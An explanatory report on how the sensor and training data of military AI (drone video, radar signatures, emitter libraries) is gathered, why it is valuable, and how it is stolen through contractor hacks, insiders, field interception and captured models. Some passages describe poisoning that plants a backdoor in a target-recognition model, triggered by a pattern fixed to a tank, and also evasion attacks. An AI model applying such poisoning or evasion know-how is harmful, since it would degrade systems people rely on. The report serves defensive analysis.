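# Protecting the sensor and training data of military AI from theft and poisoning

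## What data do military AI systems learn from, and what does protecting it mean?

Military AI systems are computer programs that armed forces use to find targets, steer drones, sort intelligence and support decisions. Most use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These examples are the training data. For a system that recognises vehicles, they are usually images labelled with what they show. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026), an article in a US military journal, describes how such a system is developed. Training uses the data to build a model, a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. Inference runs the model on new inputs, and deployment places it in a system that acts on the results. One of the article's examples is a model that classifies an image as "jeep", "truck",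 "tank" or none of these.

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. How well it works depends heavily on the examples it learns from. Protecting those examples means preventing anyone from reading or changing them without authorisation, which is hard because so many organisations handle the data.

### One recording, from capture to retraining

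One example of military data is video of a tank, filmed by a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone from above a treeline. Early in the war, human pilots flew such drones with joysticks, and the footage gradually made its way back to a central place, according to Bharat Patel, who leads defence AI and data work at the consultancy Accenture, in ChinaTalk's interview *Data is the Hard Part*. Manufacturers collect data too. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) points out that a drone company in a war zone routinely logs its aircraft's flights, and that the logs preserve traces of enemy jamming.

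Patel says that US forces often erase data from their exercises because storage costs money, or dump it in a large archive where it loses its context and people forget it exists. Ukraine has kept its footage in an archive called Avenger Labs, which holds more than five million videos on an encrypted platform that runs on a cloud service outside the country, according to the news agency UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. Much of the material is raw, but thousands of videos are labelled under headings such as tanks in winter or trucks at night.

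Military AI needs people to label its training data. "Machine learning will not save you billets. ML will cost you billets," the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, told an audience in C4ISRNet's *Pentagon's AI chief says data labeling is key to win race* (2023); billets are military posts. *The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025), which draws on large labelling projects for US defence and intelligence agencies, proposes a cycle that reduces this work. The current model suggests labels and people correct them. Images that look ambiguous, new or risky go to subject experts. The team then compares the experts' labels with the model's suggestions and retrains the model. The team labels another image only if the expected gain in performance, divided by the cost of labelling, exceeds a set threshold. Under this rule, an expert would label an image of a rare surveillance aircraft half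 hidden on a desert airstrip, but not one of a well-lit airliner. This creates a security risk, because a falsified image that the model labels with confidence may never reach an expert.

About 30 Ukrainian defence companies use Avenger Labs to train their AI, and the first agreement with an ally will admit 12 British ones. The companies work in a sandbox, an isolated computer system, and have no direct access to the videos. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Ukraine also has a secure environment called the Dataroom, which involves the US software company Palantir and lets Ukrainian defence companies train and validate their algorithms. Another US company, Enabled Intelligence, is set to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be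 used* (Hale, 2026).

Testing in the Avenger Labs sandbox essentially means counting a model's false alarms and missed targets. A model that does well is installed in the fire-control computer of an air, ground or sea drone. The "tanks" heading in the archive's menu then becomes an option in the weapon's menu, and a soldier selects it before launch.

Models need regular retraining on newer data. Verdict reports that five commercial vendors built a pipeline for the US Navy's undersea target recognition that cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days. Patel thinks this kind of speed is what armed forces need most. It also means that new data enters the weapon more often, with less time to examine each batch. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, calls for fresh verification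 whenever new data or user feedback enters a model.

Private companies therefore handle the recording at nearly every step, and governments have been slow to set terms for that work. When Kot and colleagues reviewed the data policies of Western defence organisations, only Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had published policies that gave them some control over battlefield data.

### The main kinds of data

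Video is one kind of data these systems learn from. Cameras on drones, satellites and vehicles record visible light, and thermal cameras record infrared radiation, so a warm engine stands out in their images at night.

Radar and radio receivers record signals rather than pictures, such as the pulses of an air-defence radar or the transmissions of a command post. Analysts compare these signals with an emitter library, which stores known electromagnetic signatures. A signature is the measurable pattern of emissions or reflections that makes a system recognisable. Even a tank that transmits nothing has one, because it returns a radar echo.

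Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) turns radar echoes into images. An aircraft, drone or satellite sends out pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes as if a much larger antenna had received them. SAR works in darkness and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs. The same vehicle also looks different depending on the viewing angle and the trees or walls around it, so a model needs training examples that cover all this variation.

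Under water, sonar provides images in place of a camera. US Navy drones carry models that tell fish traps from explosives, and sailors review the images before clearing a shipping lane. The software has let the Navy use ten fewer sailors on these missions, which are now two days shorter, according to gCaptain.

Text is the newest kind of data for military AI. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, already answer questions about classified documents, but they read those documents without learning from them. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would happen in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and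 with a security clearance.

In operation, military AI systems combine these kinds of data with commercial and public information. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

### Why good data is scarce

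Armed forces can own huge archives and still lack training data. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery, began in 2017 with plenty of footage, but Patel recalls that much of it contained none of the relevant targets, and the first models performed poorly in operations. A team working through the Army Research Lab wanted thermal images from a tank's own sights but found that none existed, so it had to build a recording box and mount it beside the sensor.

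Radar images are harder still to come by, since someone must fly a radar over the target. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a set that pairs real radar images with simulated ones. It gives the cost of such flights as the likely reason researchers still depended on a collection more than 20 years old. The US defence research agency DARPA released that collection, MSTAR, in the 1990s. It contains 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, mostly on grass. More than half of all studies of target recognition in radar images still use MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

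Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology set out to replace it. From April 2023 to October 2024, their project produced 194,324 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, with a Beijing company hired to collect and label the data. In the city scene alone, imaging 40 vehicles at four downward angles and every five degrees of heading requires 40 × 4 × 72 = 11,520 views with a single radar setting.

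Measuring military signatures requires special facilities. The United Kingdom has a single sovereign capability for measuring the radar signatures of large land vehicles, which the company Thales will run with about nine specialists, according to *Ensuring the future of UK radar measurement capability*, from the government laboratory Dstl. The facility has measured Britain's new Challenger 3 tank, but adversaries do not make their tanks available for such measurements.

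Secrecy further reduces the supply of data. *DOD, partners find data sharing challenging* (Vergun, 2024) reports that Bill Streilein, chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI office, called classification a barrier to sharing data with industry and foreign partners. The shortage affects testing as much as training, because testers can need data on a wider range of conditions than anyone can feasibly collect. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists this limit among the main obstacles to checking defence AI.

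Intelligence officials call such rare sources "exquisite." Ruiz (2026), in *Machine Overmatch*, contrasts the "exquisite" intelligence that US agencies have long prized with the bulk data that China's hackers gather. Poulson, in *The next year of AI target analysis*, describes "exquisite" systems as a small number of expensive government spy satellites, and quotes a product manager at the AI company Anthropic who compared seeing a tank three times a year with such a system to tracking it continuously. By extension, exquisite data is sensor data of rare quality that is expensive or dangerous to collect and hard to replace. "Exquisite data" does not seem to be an established term for AI training data in published work, but it describes some of that data well.

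Developers who cannot collect enough examples often start with a pretrained model, which has already learned general visual patterns from a very large and often public dataset. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set. Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that the practice is spreading into military work because building such systems without pretrained models or open datasets is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. They faced the same shortage and had to assemble their own small set of military vehicle images.

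Reusing an existing model changes what there is to protect. Suppose a developer takes a model trained on ten million public photographs and fine-tunes it on 2,000 secret thermal images. The defence ministry can secure the thermal images, but it had no control over the photographs, which make up 99.98 per cent of the examples. A fault in the photographs can carry over into every model built on the original one.

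### Confidentiality and integrity

The NSA uses the US intelligence community's definition of data security, which covers unauthorised "discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". This includes two separate aims, confidentiality (preventing unauthorised people from reading the data) and integrity (preventing them from changing it). A spy who copies an emitter library breaches its confidentiality without changing any entries. Someone who adds false labels to a public collection of tank photographs breaches only its integrity, because the collection was not secret.

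The usual tools of computer security protect data better against theft than against poisoning. Encryption and access controls keep out unauthorized readers, but the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, finds that they would not adequately deal with poisoned training data, which requires filtering the data itself. Cryptographic hashes offer more protection against tampering. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any later change to the file produces a different code. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed, but not that it was correct to begin with. If an analyst labels drone footage of a wooden decoy "tank" before the hash is computed, the hash will still match despite the mistake. For this reason, the intelligence community's definition of integrity also includes provenance, the documented origin of the data and of every later change to it.

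### Theft, poisoning, deception and honest error

Suppose a model has learned to recognise a missile launcher from 10,000 thermal images. If a thief copies the images, the model still works as well as before, and its owners may not notice the theft. But the thief can now see, for instance, that almost every launcher in the set stands in the open in summer. An adversary may not even need to steal the images, because capturing the model or querying it repeatedly can reveal something about its training data. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) sets out to measure this risk for military systems.

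Data poisoning happens before or during training. The attacker alters some of the images or labels, or adds false ones, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The finished model then has this fault, and so does every weapon that carries a copy.

In an evasion attack, the attacker deceives a model while it is in use, without altering the model or its training data. The attacker changes what the sensor sees, perhaps by fixing a specially designed pattern to the launcher's roof, and the effect lasts only while the pattern is in view. The research organisation RAND judged that evasion attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic work implies, because they require extensive knowledge and cheaper methods often work better. Stolen training data would supply some of that knowledge, so a failure of confidentiality can make evasion easier.

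An attacker can also combine poisoning with deception. In the scenario that Liezenga and colleagues consider realistic for the military, the attacker first poisons the training images to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is present. Later the attacker attaches the same pattern to a real tank.

Training data often has flaws that no adversary caused. Models trained on MSTAR tend to classify vehicles by the ground around them, according to *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), so they may fail where the ground is different. A US Navy SBIR request for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, describes recognition software made for plain seabeds that cannot separate targets from abundant marine life. *Simulating the Skies* (Grimes, Green and colleagues, 2025) observes that,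 in air defence, details of individual drones and missiles are limited and quickly become obsolete. A model may therefore encounter a variant that did not exist when its training data was collected. NSA treats this as "data drift", a risk that begins with deployment, whereas malicious modification is a risk from the moment of collection.

It can be hard to tell an accident from an attack by looking only at the data. Research cited by Cook and Klawa found that, on average, more than 3 per cent of the examples in widely used test sets were mislabelled. At that rate, the invented launcher dataset would contain about 300 accidental errors, and another 100 labels changed by a saboteur could be hard to distinguish from them.

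## Why are the electromagnetic signatures of air-defence systems worth stealing?

A ground-based air-defence system uses radar to find aircraft and guide missiles towards them. The radar has to transmit to do this, and any suitable receiver within range can record the transmission. Air forces collect such recordings, work out which system produced each one and load the results into their aircraft, so that a pilot who flies into the beam of a missile radar gets a warning identifying the missile. A state that steals the recordings gets the results of that work without doing it. If the recordings are of its own radars, it also learns how much its opponents know about them.

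### What a radar signature consists of

Most air-defence radars send out short pulses of radio energy and measure the echoes. A receiver's standard record of each pulse contains its time of arrival, frequency, pulse width (how long it lasted), the direction it came from and its strength (Agnihotri and Kaur, 2026, *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*).

Other parts of the signature appear only over many pulses. One is the interval between pulses, measured from their arrival times. Another is the scan pattern, how the pulses' strength rises and falls as the radar's beam moves. A search radar that turns once every ten seconds produces a burst of strong pulses every ten seconds, while a radar tracking an aircraft keeps its beam on the aircraft, so the pulses stay strong.

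These values give clues to what a radar is for. Normally an echo should return before the next pulse leaves, or the radar may match it to the wrong pulse. Radio waves travel at 300,000 kilometres a second and must go out and back, so an interval of T seconds between pulses allows a range of up to 300,000 × T ÷ 2 kilometres. An interval of one millisecond gives 150 kilometres, which suits a search radar, while a tenth of a millisecond gives only 15. Radar designers have ways round this limit, so the interval doesn't prove what a radar is for.

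Small differences between components also make each transmitter's pulses slightly different from those of other units of the same model. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded radar pulses from 12 software-defined radios, which generate their signals with a program. They bought all 12 in one batch to keep the differences small. When the signal was about 300 times stronger than the background noise, their best neural network scored above 0.98 out of 1 at telling the radios apart. When the signal was only ten times stronger than the noise, the score fell to 0.71 for one type of pulse and 0.57 for the other. When signal and noise were equally strong, every method performed close to chance.

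White and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. They had set the radios' filters in a way that exaggerated the differences between radios, and they trained and tested the network on a single receiver channel in a single session. They warn that a model may learn the quirks of the receiver or the day instead of those of the transmitter. They also recorded the radios the next day, and again after warming them on a hot plate, but left those comparisons to later work. If the method works in the field, a signature could identify an individual radar as well as its type, and could expose a decoy that imitates it.

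### Collecting signatures

Specialised intelligence aircraft collect some of these signatures. *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025), a paper from the London think tank RUSI, gives the example of the British Rivet Joint aircraft that flew over the Black Sea during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The aircraft probably gathered signals from various Russian air-defence systems and combat aircraft, at times at considerable risk to their crews.

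A recorded signal is of little use until someone identifies its source. Analysts have to notice the signal among a huge number of others, isolate it and propose an identification. Ideally, they then confirm it by matching the signal to a system whose location they already know. They add or update an entry in the emitter library only after these steps. This work also produces the label for training a machine-learning model on the recording.

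Modern fighters also record radar signals automatically on ordinary missions. Bronk thinks these recordings can be more useful than those from intelligence aircraft, because radar crews are more careful about what they transmit when a known intelligence aircraft is nearby. The fighters collect terabytes of data a day, far more than analysts can examine by hand. Software can now filter out known signals and leave the unfamiliar ones for analysts. The Royal Air Force found that such tools analysed data from one of its frontline platforms more than 200 times as fast as before.

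### From a signal to an identification

Pulses from different radars arrive mixed together, so software has to sort them by source before it can identify the radars, and sorting errors carry over into the identification. Courtat, Deveraux and colleagues write in *AI for Electromagnetic Warfare*, a paper from the defence company Thales, that an aircraft's receiver may have to handle tens of millions of pulses a second. Agnihotri and Kaur tested a neural network for sorting on batches of simulated pulses from about nine radars each. Their best version scored 0.58 out of 1.

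The traditional way to identify a sorted signal is to look it up. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, calls this "a memory game". Operators once looked through printed tables, and computers now search an emitter library. The simplest library entries give a minimum and maximum value for each feature, and a signal matches an entry if every measured value falls within its range. If a signal matches no entry, the system reports it as unknown and stores it for analysts.

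A trained classifier instead gives each new signal a score for every radar on its list and reports the highest-scoring one. It can use patterns too complicated to write down as ranges. But a basic classifier has no "unknown" on its list, so it gives a new radar the name of one already there. *Online Specific Emitter Identification via Collision-Alleviated Signal Hash* (2025) notes that even existing methods designed to cope with new transmitters often mistake them for familiar ones.

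One remedy is to let the classifier leave some signals unidentified. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, built one that calculates an uncertainty score for each signal and does not identify the signal when the score exceeds a threshold. On simulated radar pulses buried in noise 100 times stronger, this improved accuracy on the signals it did identify by up to 46 per cent. The drawback is that some signals remain unidentified. Suppose a classifier identifies all of 100 signals and gets 60 right. With a threshold, it might identify only 50 and get 45 right. Its accuracy would rise from 60 to 90 per cent, but the crew would be left with 50 unidentified signals.

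Air University's *Implementing ML & AI for Automatic ELINT Identification*, a US Air Force research proposal, describes automated equipment that has trouble telling ships and missile sites from fighter aircraft by their signals. Human operators can often identify what the equipment cannot, but they need time, and the proposal warns that in a war this delay would probably lead to massive losses.

### Reprogramming an aircraft

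An aircraft carries part of the library as its mission data file. The file lists the signals the aircraft is likely to meet and may also set the response to each, such as a particular jamming signal. When a radar changes, someone has to update the file.

The US Air Force divides this work into four steps: detect the change, determine its impact, reprogram the file and load it onto the aircraft. Vedula and colleagues asked specialists how long the work took in 2021. Collecting a signal took from a day to several years, depending mainly on whether the radar transmitted while the right sensor was nearby. Writing the new mission data took six months on average but under a week in an emergency, and sometimes the necessary intelligence never arrived. Loading the file usually took about three days.

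Several organisations handle these signatures. In Britain, one centre analyses most of the signals and updates the threat library, while others prepare the files for particular aircraft. One of these, a laboratory shared with Australia and Canada, prepares the files for the F-35. The same signature therefore exists in several places and formats, and a thief needs access to only one copy.

### Modes held back for wartime

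Armed forces avoid using some radar settings in peacetime so that nobody can record them. The US military calls these settings wartime reserve modes. *JP 3-85*, its 2020 doctrine on the electromagnetic spectrum, defines them as characteristics and operating procedures that help in war if opposing commanders do not know or understand them beforehand. An opponent who knows them in advance could exploit or neutralise them. The definition also covers communications, weapons and threat-recognition equipment.

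Twelve American F-35s arrived in Germany in early 2022, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and gathered signals along NATO's eastern border. In Air Force Times' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), their commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, recalls that the aircraft failed to identify a Russian SA-20 missile system that intelligence had already identified. Andrle said the SA-20 was "potentially" in a reserve mode that the Americans had not seen before. The aircraft flagged the signal, specialists updated the data and loaded it back, and NATO aircraft could then recognise the system.

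Bronk writes more definitely than Andrle that Russian air defences were using "war modes" that NATO had never recorded. Bronk adds that the crews were in no direct danger because they already knew where this SA-20 was. In a war, they would probably face unfamiliar signals from systems that nobody had located.

One recording of a radar's reserve mode can be worth more than thousands of routine ones. Suppose an air force has 5,000 recordings of a radar, all in its peacetime mode, but in a war the radar would use a reserve mode for 80 per cent of its transmissions. A library built from those recordings could identify at most 20 per cent of the radar's wartime transmissions. Another 5,000 peacetime recordings would not improve that figure, but one good recording of the reserve mode could raise it to nearly 100 per cent. Such recordings are also scarce, because an air force can collect them only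 when the radar's crew uses that mode.

A single recording of a radar might be enough to add a rough entry to a library but not to train a dependable classifier. Courtat and colleagues point out that intercepted radar signals usually have missing pulses, are shorter than the full pattern and may contain pulses from other radars. However, researchers are working on methods that learn to recognise a new transmitter from a few samples.

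The recording matters just as much to the country that owns the radar. If that country finds its reserve mode in an opponent's signal library, it knows the opponent has recorded the mode and can prepare a different one before a war. If the mode isn't there, the country can use it with more confidence.

### What a thief gains

A state whose aircraft may have to face a radar can use the radar's signature to recognise and jam it. A fighter's jammer is usually too weak to drown out a large ground radar with noise, so it needs a signal tailored to the way that radar transmits. Some jammers, for example, send back slightly altered copies of the radar's pulses so the aircraft appears to be at the wrong distance. Bronk describes how an attacker could break into an air-defence system's computers, study how they process incoming signals and then design a jamming signal that makes real aircraft disappear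 from the screen or false ones appear.

Theft also saves a state the years of flights and analysis needed to build a complete library. Real recordings are hard to get any other way. Secrecy and export rules keep operational recordings out of published research, so Agnihotri and Kaur trained their network on simulated radar signals. A thief with thousands of labelled recordings could train a classifier on real signals.

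Some stolen files would be much less useful than others. Courtat and colleagues explain that a sensor's library is specific to that sensor, so its signatures cannot simply be reused in another. National databases describe signals in more general terms, but converting entries between the two is complicated and incomplete. A mission data file copied from an aircraft might therefore be hard for a thief to use in their own aircraft, but it would still show which radars its owner expected to meet.

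Stolen data can also reveal what the owner's model was not trained on. Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, made this point before the current generation of military AI existed. Breaking Defense reports his view that an adversary with a system's training data can work out its likely blind spots: "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system."

This was an expert's judgement, not an experimental result, and it applies more strictly to libraries than to trained models. If a value lies outside every range in a library, the lookup will fail. A classifier may still recognise a signal that was missing from its training data, because it may have learned features that the signal shares with those it was trained on. A thief could therefore use stolen training data to identify where a classifier is likely to fail, but would have to check, for instance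 by training a similar model on the same data.

### A library with a gap

The library below contains three invented emitters. The values do not describe any real system.

| Emitter | Frequency (gigahertz) | Pulse width (microseconds) | Interval between pulses (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, search radar | 2.9–3.1 | 10–14 | 2,000–2,400 |
| B, tracking radar | 5.4–5.6 | 1–2 | 400–500 |
| C, guidance radar | 9.2–9.5 | 0.4–0.8 | 100–150 |

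An aircraft receives a signal at 5.5 gigahertz with pulses of 1.5 microseconds, 450 microseconds apart. All three values lie within the ranges for B, so the system reports B. Later it receives a signal with the same frequency and pulse width but an interval of 700 microseconds. That interval is too long for B, and the frequency rules out A and C, so the system reports "unknown".

Suppose that the country that built B steals the library. Its engineers know that B can operate at any interval from 400 to 900 microseconds. The library covers only 400 to 500, or 20 per cent of that range, so any setting above 500 would produce an "unknown". Before the theft, the engineers could only guess which settings their opponent had recorded. A crew might have used 800 microseconds during an exercise three years ago, for example, and nobody could be sure whether a foreign aircraft was listening. The stolen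 table shows that the library contains no such recording.

An aircraft whose mission data file lacks a radar's signature can still detect the signal and tell where it came from, but it cannot identify the radar. Bronk notes that if a force has all its own and its allies' signals on file, it can in theory presume that any unknown signal is hostile. Even then, the crew does not know which missile it faces or how far away it needs to stay, and the file has no jamming signal ready for that radar.

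The library's owner could try to close the gap in advance by widening B's range to 400–900 microseconds, but a friendly radar with the same frequency and pulse width and an interval of 800 microseconds would then also match B. Setting the range therefore involves a tradeoff between gaps in coverage and false alarms.

A basic classifier trained on radars A, B and C could make a more dangerous mistake. It would have to label a new radar at 7.5 gigahertz, between B and C, as one of those three. If it labelled the radar C, the crew might prepare for the wrong missile without any sign that the identification was in doubt.

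### How quickly the value fades

All of this assumes the stolen data is still accurate. For much of the twentieth century, a signature could stay valid for years because the radar's hardware fixed most of its features. Bronk reports that Russian and Chinese forces now regularly reprogram most of their best-known ground-based and naval radars through a simple USB connection. Vedula and colleagues describe software-defined radars that create entirely new signals while operating and switch rapidly between them, so comparing a signal with stored signatures no longer identifies the radar. They conclude that the US Air Force would need to update its systems within seconds or minutes to counter the most adaptable radars.

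A stolen library of signatures can go out of date quickly. If 10 per cent of the entries still valid became obsolete each month, only 28 per cent of the library would be valid after a year (0.9^12). Real signatures would not all go out of date at the same rate. An old radar with fixed electronics may keep the same signature until it retires, and even a programmable radar has to stay within the limits of its antenna and transmitter. An unused reserve mode may also stay the same for years, unless its owner suspects that someone has recorded it.

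Rivals can also collect many signatures themselves. If NATO fighters routinely record Russian radars from outside Russian airspace, other countries with suitable aircraft, ships or satellites can do much the same. Stealing a recording of a radar that transmits every day would do little more than save a rival some time. Recordings of reserve modes and of radars deep inside a country are much more worth stealing, as are the labels that link signals to particular systems.

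A state can record the signatures of its own radars at home, so its strongest reason to steal an opponent's copies is probably to learn which signals the opponent has missed. It cannot learn this by intercepting signals, however many it collects, because the information exists only in the opponent's library and training data, or in a model trained on them.

Knowledge of a gap also becomes less useful once the gap is exploited, because any aircraft that picks up a radar transmitting in an unrecorded mode can store the signal, as the F-35s did in 2022. Many armed forces hope to eliminate the delay in countering such signals with cognitive electronic warfare, in which software on the aircraft analyses an unfamiliar signal and produces a jamming response almost immediately. In 2025 Bronk still saw major obstacles to using it widely, including the risk that allied aircraft might mistake the new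 jamming signals for hostile ones.

For now, how long a gap lasts depends on how fast the other side can update its files. Vedula and colleagues found that this takes six months on average, so a gap could outlast a short war. In a 2021 test, however, the US Air Force sent a library update to an F-16 in flight, and an update that fast might close a gap before the aircraft landed.

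## How can the data be stolen, directly or through the trained model?

An adversary can copy military sensor data from a computer that stores it, get it from an employee, or record the same signals in the field. An adversary who cannot get the data may still be able to work out part of it from a model trained on it, especially after capturing a weapon that carries the model. Most publicly known thefts involved computer networks and employees. The evidence that training data can be recovered from models comes from laboratory experiments, only a few of which used radar, radio or aerial data.

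### Contractor networks

In January and February 2018, hackers broke into the computers of a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a US Navy organisation that develops submarines and underwater weapons, and took 614 gigabytes of data. Nakashima and Sonne reported the breach that June in *China hacked a Navy contractor*, published in The Washington Post. According to the full story, which the Concord Monitor also printed, the stolen data included material on a secret project called Sea Dragon, signals and sensor data, information about cryptographic systems from submarine radio rooms, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. Defense News describes Sea Dragon as a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines.

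All of this was reportedly on the contractor's unclassified network. Officials said the material would count as classified once combined. Training datasets have the same problem, because building one means combining recordings. A single sonar recording might reveal little, but 5,000 of them, labelled and sorted by distance, could show how far away the sonar can detect a submarine.

James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander, told the Post that the library could give China "a reasonable idea" of what the United States knew about its radars. He added that the sensor data could help China judge how far away US forces could detect its submarines. Stavridis had no independent knowledge of the breach.

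The whole account rests on anonymous officials. They blamed a Guangdong division of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, and did not name the contractor. A Navy spokesman said companies must report such incidents but declined to discuss details. The Chinese embassy said it knew nothing about the hacking, according to NBC News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive data from U.S. Navy contractor, report says*. Other outlets, including DW and Fortune (*Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles*, 2018), repeated the Post's findings without confirming them separately. Nobody has said publicly whether the Navy used the stolen recordings to train AI models.

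Contractors have remained a target. In 2022 three US agencies warned that Russian hackers had spent two years taking information from companies cleared to handle secrets. Geekweek's *Rosyjscy hakerzy znowu w akcji. Wojsko USA zagrożone* lists target identification and data analysis among the affected fields. The agencies said the hackers had obtained important unclassified information but did not say whether they had also obtained secrets.

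In July 2025 the US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, disclosed a breach of an unclassified website for managing contracts. People close to the matter said the intruders had reached companies' proprietary technology and possibly information about surveillance satellites, according to SC Media's *US intelligence site breached*. The same month, hackers claimed to have taken 250 gigabytes of data from NPO Mars, which makes control systems for Russian warships. SC Media's *Extensive data compromise purportedly impacts Russian defense contractor* reports that a leaked sample contained technical manuals, certificates and agreements.

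In February 2025 the security vendor Hudson Rock found that malicious software had collected log-in details from employees of Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Honeywell, for as little as $10 per computer. SC Media's *Infostealers target major US defense contractors, military personnel* explains that the software gets in when an employee downloads something like an infected PDF or an add-on for a game. Other hackers write emails tailored to particular employees. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) describes a group linked to Chinese intelligence that made such emails convincing by imitating companies' web addresses and inventing online profiles. Its members also recruited linguists at Chinese universities to interpret what they stole.

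Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* reported in November 2026 that intruders had exploited a software vulnerability to reach the controls of Cloud One, which runs scores of Air Force applications. One of these combines air-defence radar data from across North America. Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had taken any data. A day or so later, the Associated Press's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* quoted another unnamed person, who called the breach a minor nuisance that had affected no critical or classified systems. The Air Force declined to discuss the breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

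### Insiders

An employee with access to the data can simply copy it. In January 2023 a company in the Los Angeles area hired an engineer, Chenguang Gong, to manage the design of circuits for its infrared sensors. Satellites use such sensors to detect missile launches, and aircraft use them to spot incoming heat-seeking missiles. Between 30 March and 26 April, Gong copied more than 3,600 files from a work laptop to three personal storage devices. He copied over 1,800 of them after accepting a job with a competitor. Gong pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets and in November 2025 was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

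Many of the files had markings such as "export controlled", but Gong was still able to copy them. ClearanceJobs' *How One Engineer Fed U.S. Military Tech to China* (2025) reports that the theft was discovered when a technician noticed an unauthorised flash drive in Gong's workstation. Prosecutors said Gong had applied to Chinese government talent programmes for years, but his guilty plea covered only the theft.

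Gong took sensor designs, not recordings, but designs can still help an adversary understand a recognition model. They show how the sensor turns heat into an image and how faint a target it can detect, which an adversary could use to simulate images close to those in the training data.

Tromblay, writing for the US think tank ITIF, considers insiders the most damaging route for Chinese espionage against American companies. This judgement is based on known cases, so it leaves out undetected insiders and hackers. AI may increase the risk from insiders because many more people handle a labelled dataset than a blueprint, including labelling teams, who have to open the images to do their work.

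### Recording signals in the field

Recording a radar's transmissions requires no access to the owner's computers. In *China's military AI detects secret radar links*, Chen reports that a Chinese military research team's software picked out similar signals in the South China Sea, Guam, the Marshall Islands and the Aleutian Islands. The researchers concluded that US radars in these places were working together. They said it was the first time the Chinese military had publicly shown that it could gather this kind of intelligence worldwide. These claims come only from the researchers, and the United States has no reason to confirm them.

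Recordings made this way lack reliable labels unless the listener already knows the source. The United States feared such a case when Turkey, a NATO ally and F-35 programme partner, bought the Russian S-400 air-defence system. It removed Turkey from the programme when the first parts arrived in July 2019. The White House argued that the F-35 could not operate alongside a Russian system that would collect intelligence on it.

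The worry was more about radar echoes than transmissions. The F-35's shape and coating weaken its echo by an amount that depends on the angle and the radar's frequency. An S-400 in Turkey could have tracked Turkish F-35s daily from many angles, and its operators would have known from flight plans which aircraft they were watching. The echoes, labelled using the flight plans, would have formed a training set. Russian radars elsewhere get only occasional views of F-35s, which often carry reflectors in peacetime to disguise their true echo.

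Turkey replied that it would keep the S-400 separate from NATO systems and proposed a joint group to study the risk. The United States withheld the aircraft, so the data collection it feared did not happen in Turkey.

### Telemetry from commercial drones

Drones constantly record telemetry, which is data about their own position, movements, power use and radio transmissions. Some drones send it back to the manufacturer or a service provider. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, Falco (2026), an aerospace engineer at Cornell University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that telemetry can be more valuable to China than a drone's pictures. According to Falco, high power use with a steady position and little movement suggests that a drone is watching a fixed site, while bursts of movement with changing power use suggest that it is following something.

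Falco argues in expert testimony that China could combine telemetry from many drones to predict US weapons tests and operations, and that machine learning has removed the main obstacle, the shortage of analysts. The testimony does not document a case in which China has done this.

Telemetry can also reveal what a training dataset covers without exposing any of its images. Suppose a team builds a dataset by flying a drone around a tank at heights of 50, 100 and 150 metres, always between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. Someone with the flight logs would know that the dataset contains no views from 400 metres and none at night.

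### Captured equipment

Armed forces have long had to plan for losing equipment that holds data. In April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that intercepts signals, collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the equipment and files on the way down but could not destroy them all. Expendable drones make such losses routine, and a drone that recognises targets by itself has to carry its model on board.

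A captured drone may hold recordings from its last flight, but probably not the dataset used to train its model. The captor does get the model, and can study it in two ways. With black-box access, the captor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, the captor can also read the numbers inside the model and follow each step of a calculation. Encryption may prevent white-box access, but the drone must decrypt the model to run it.

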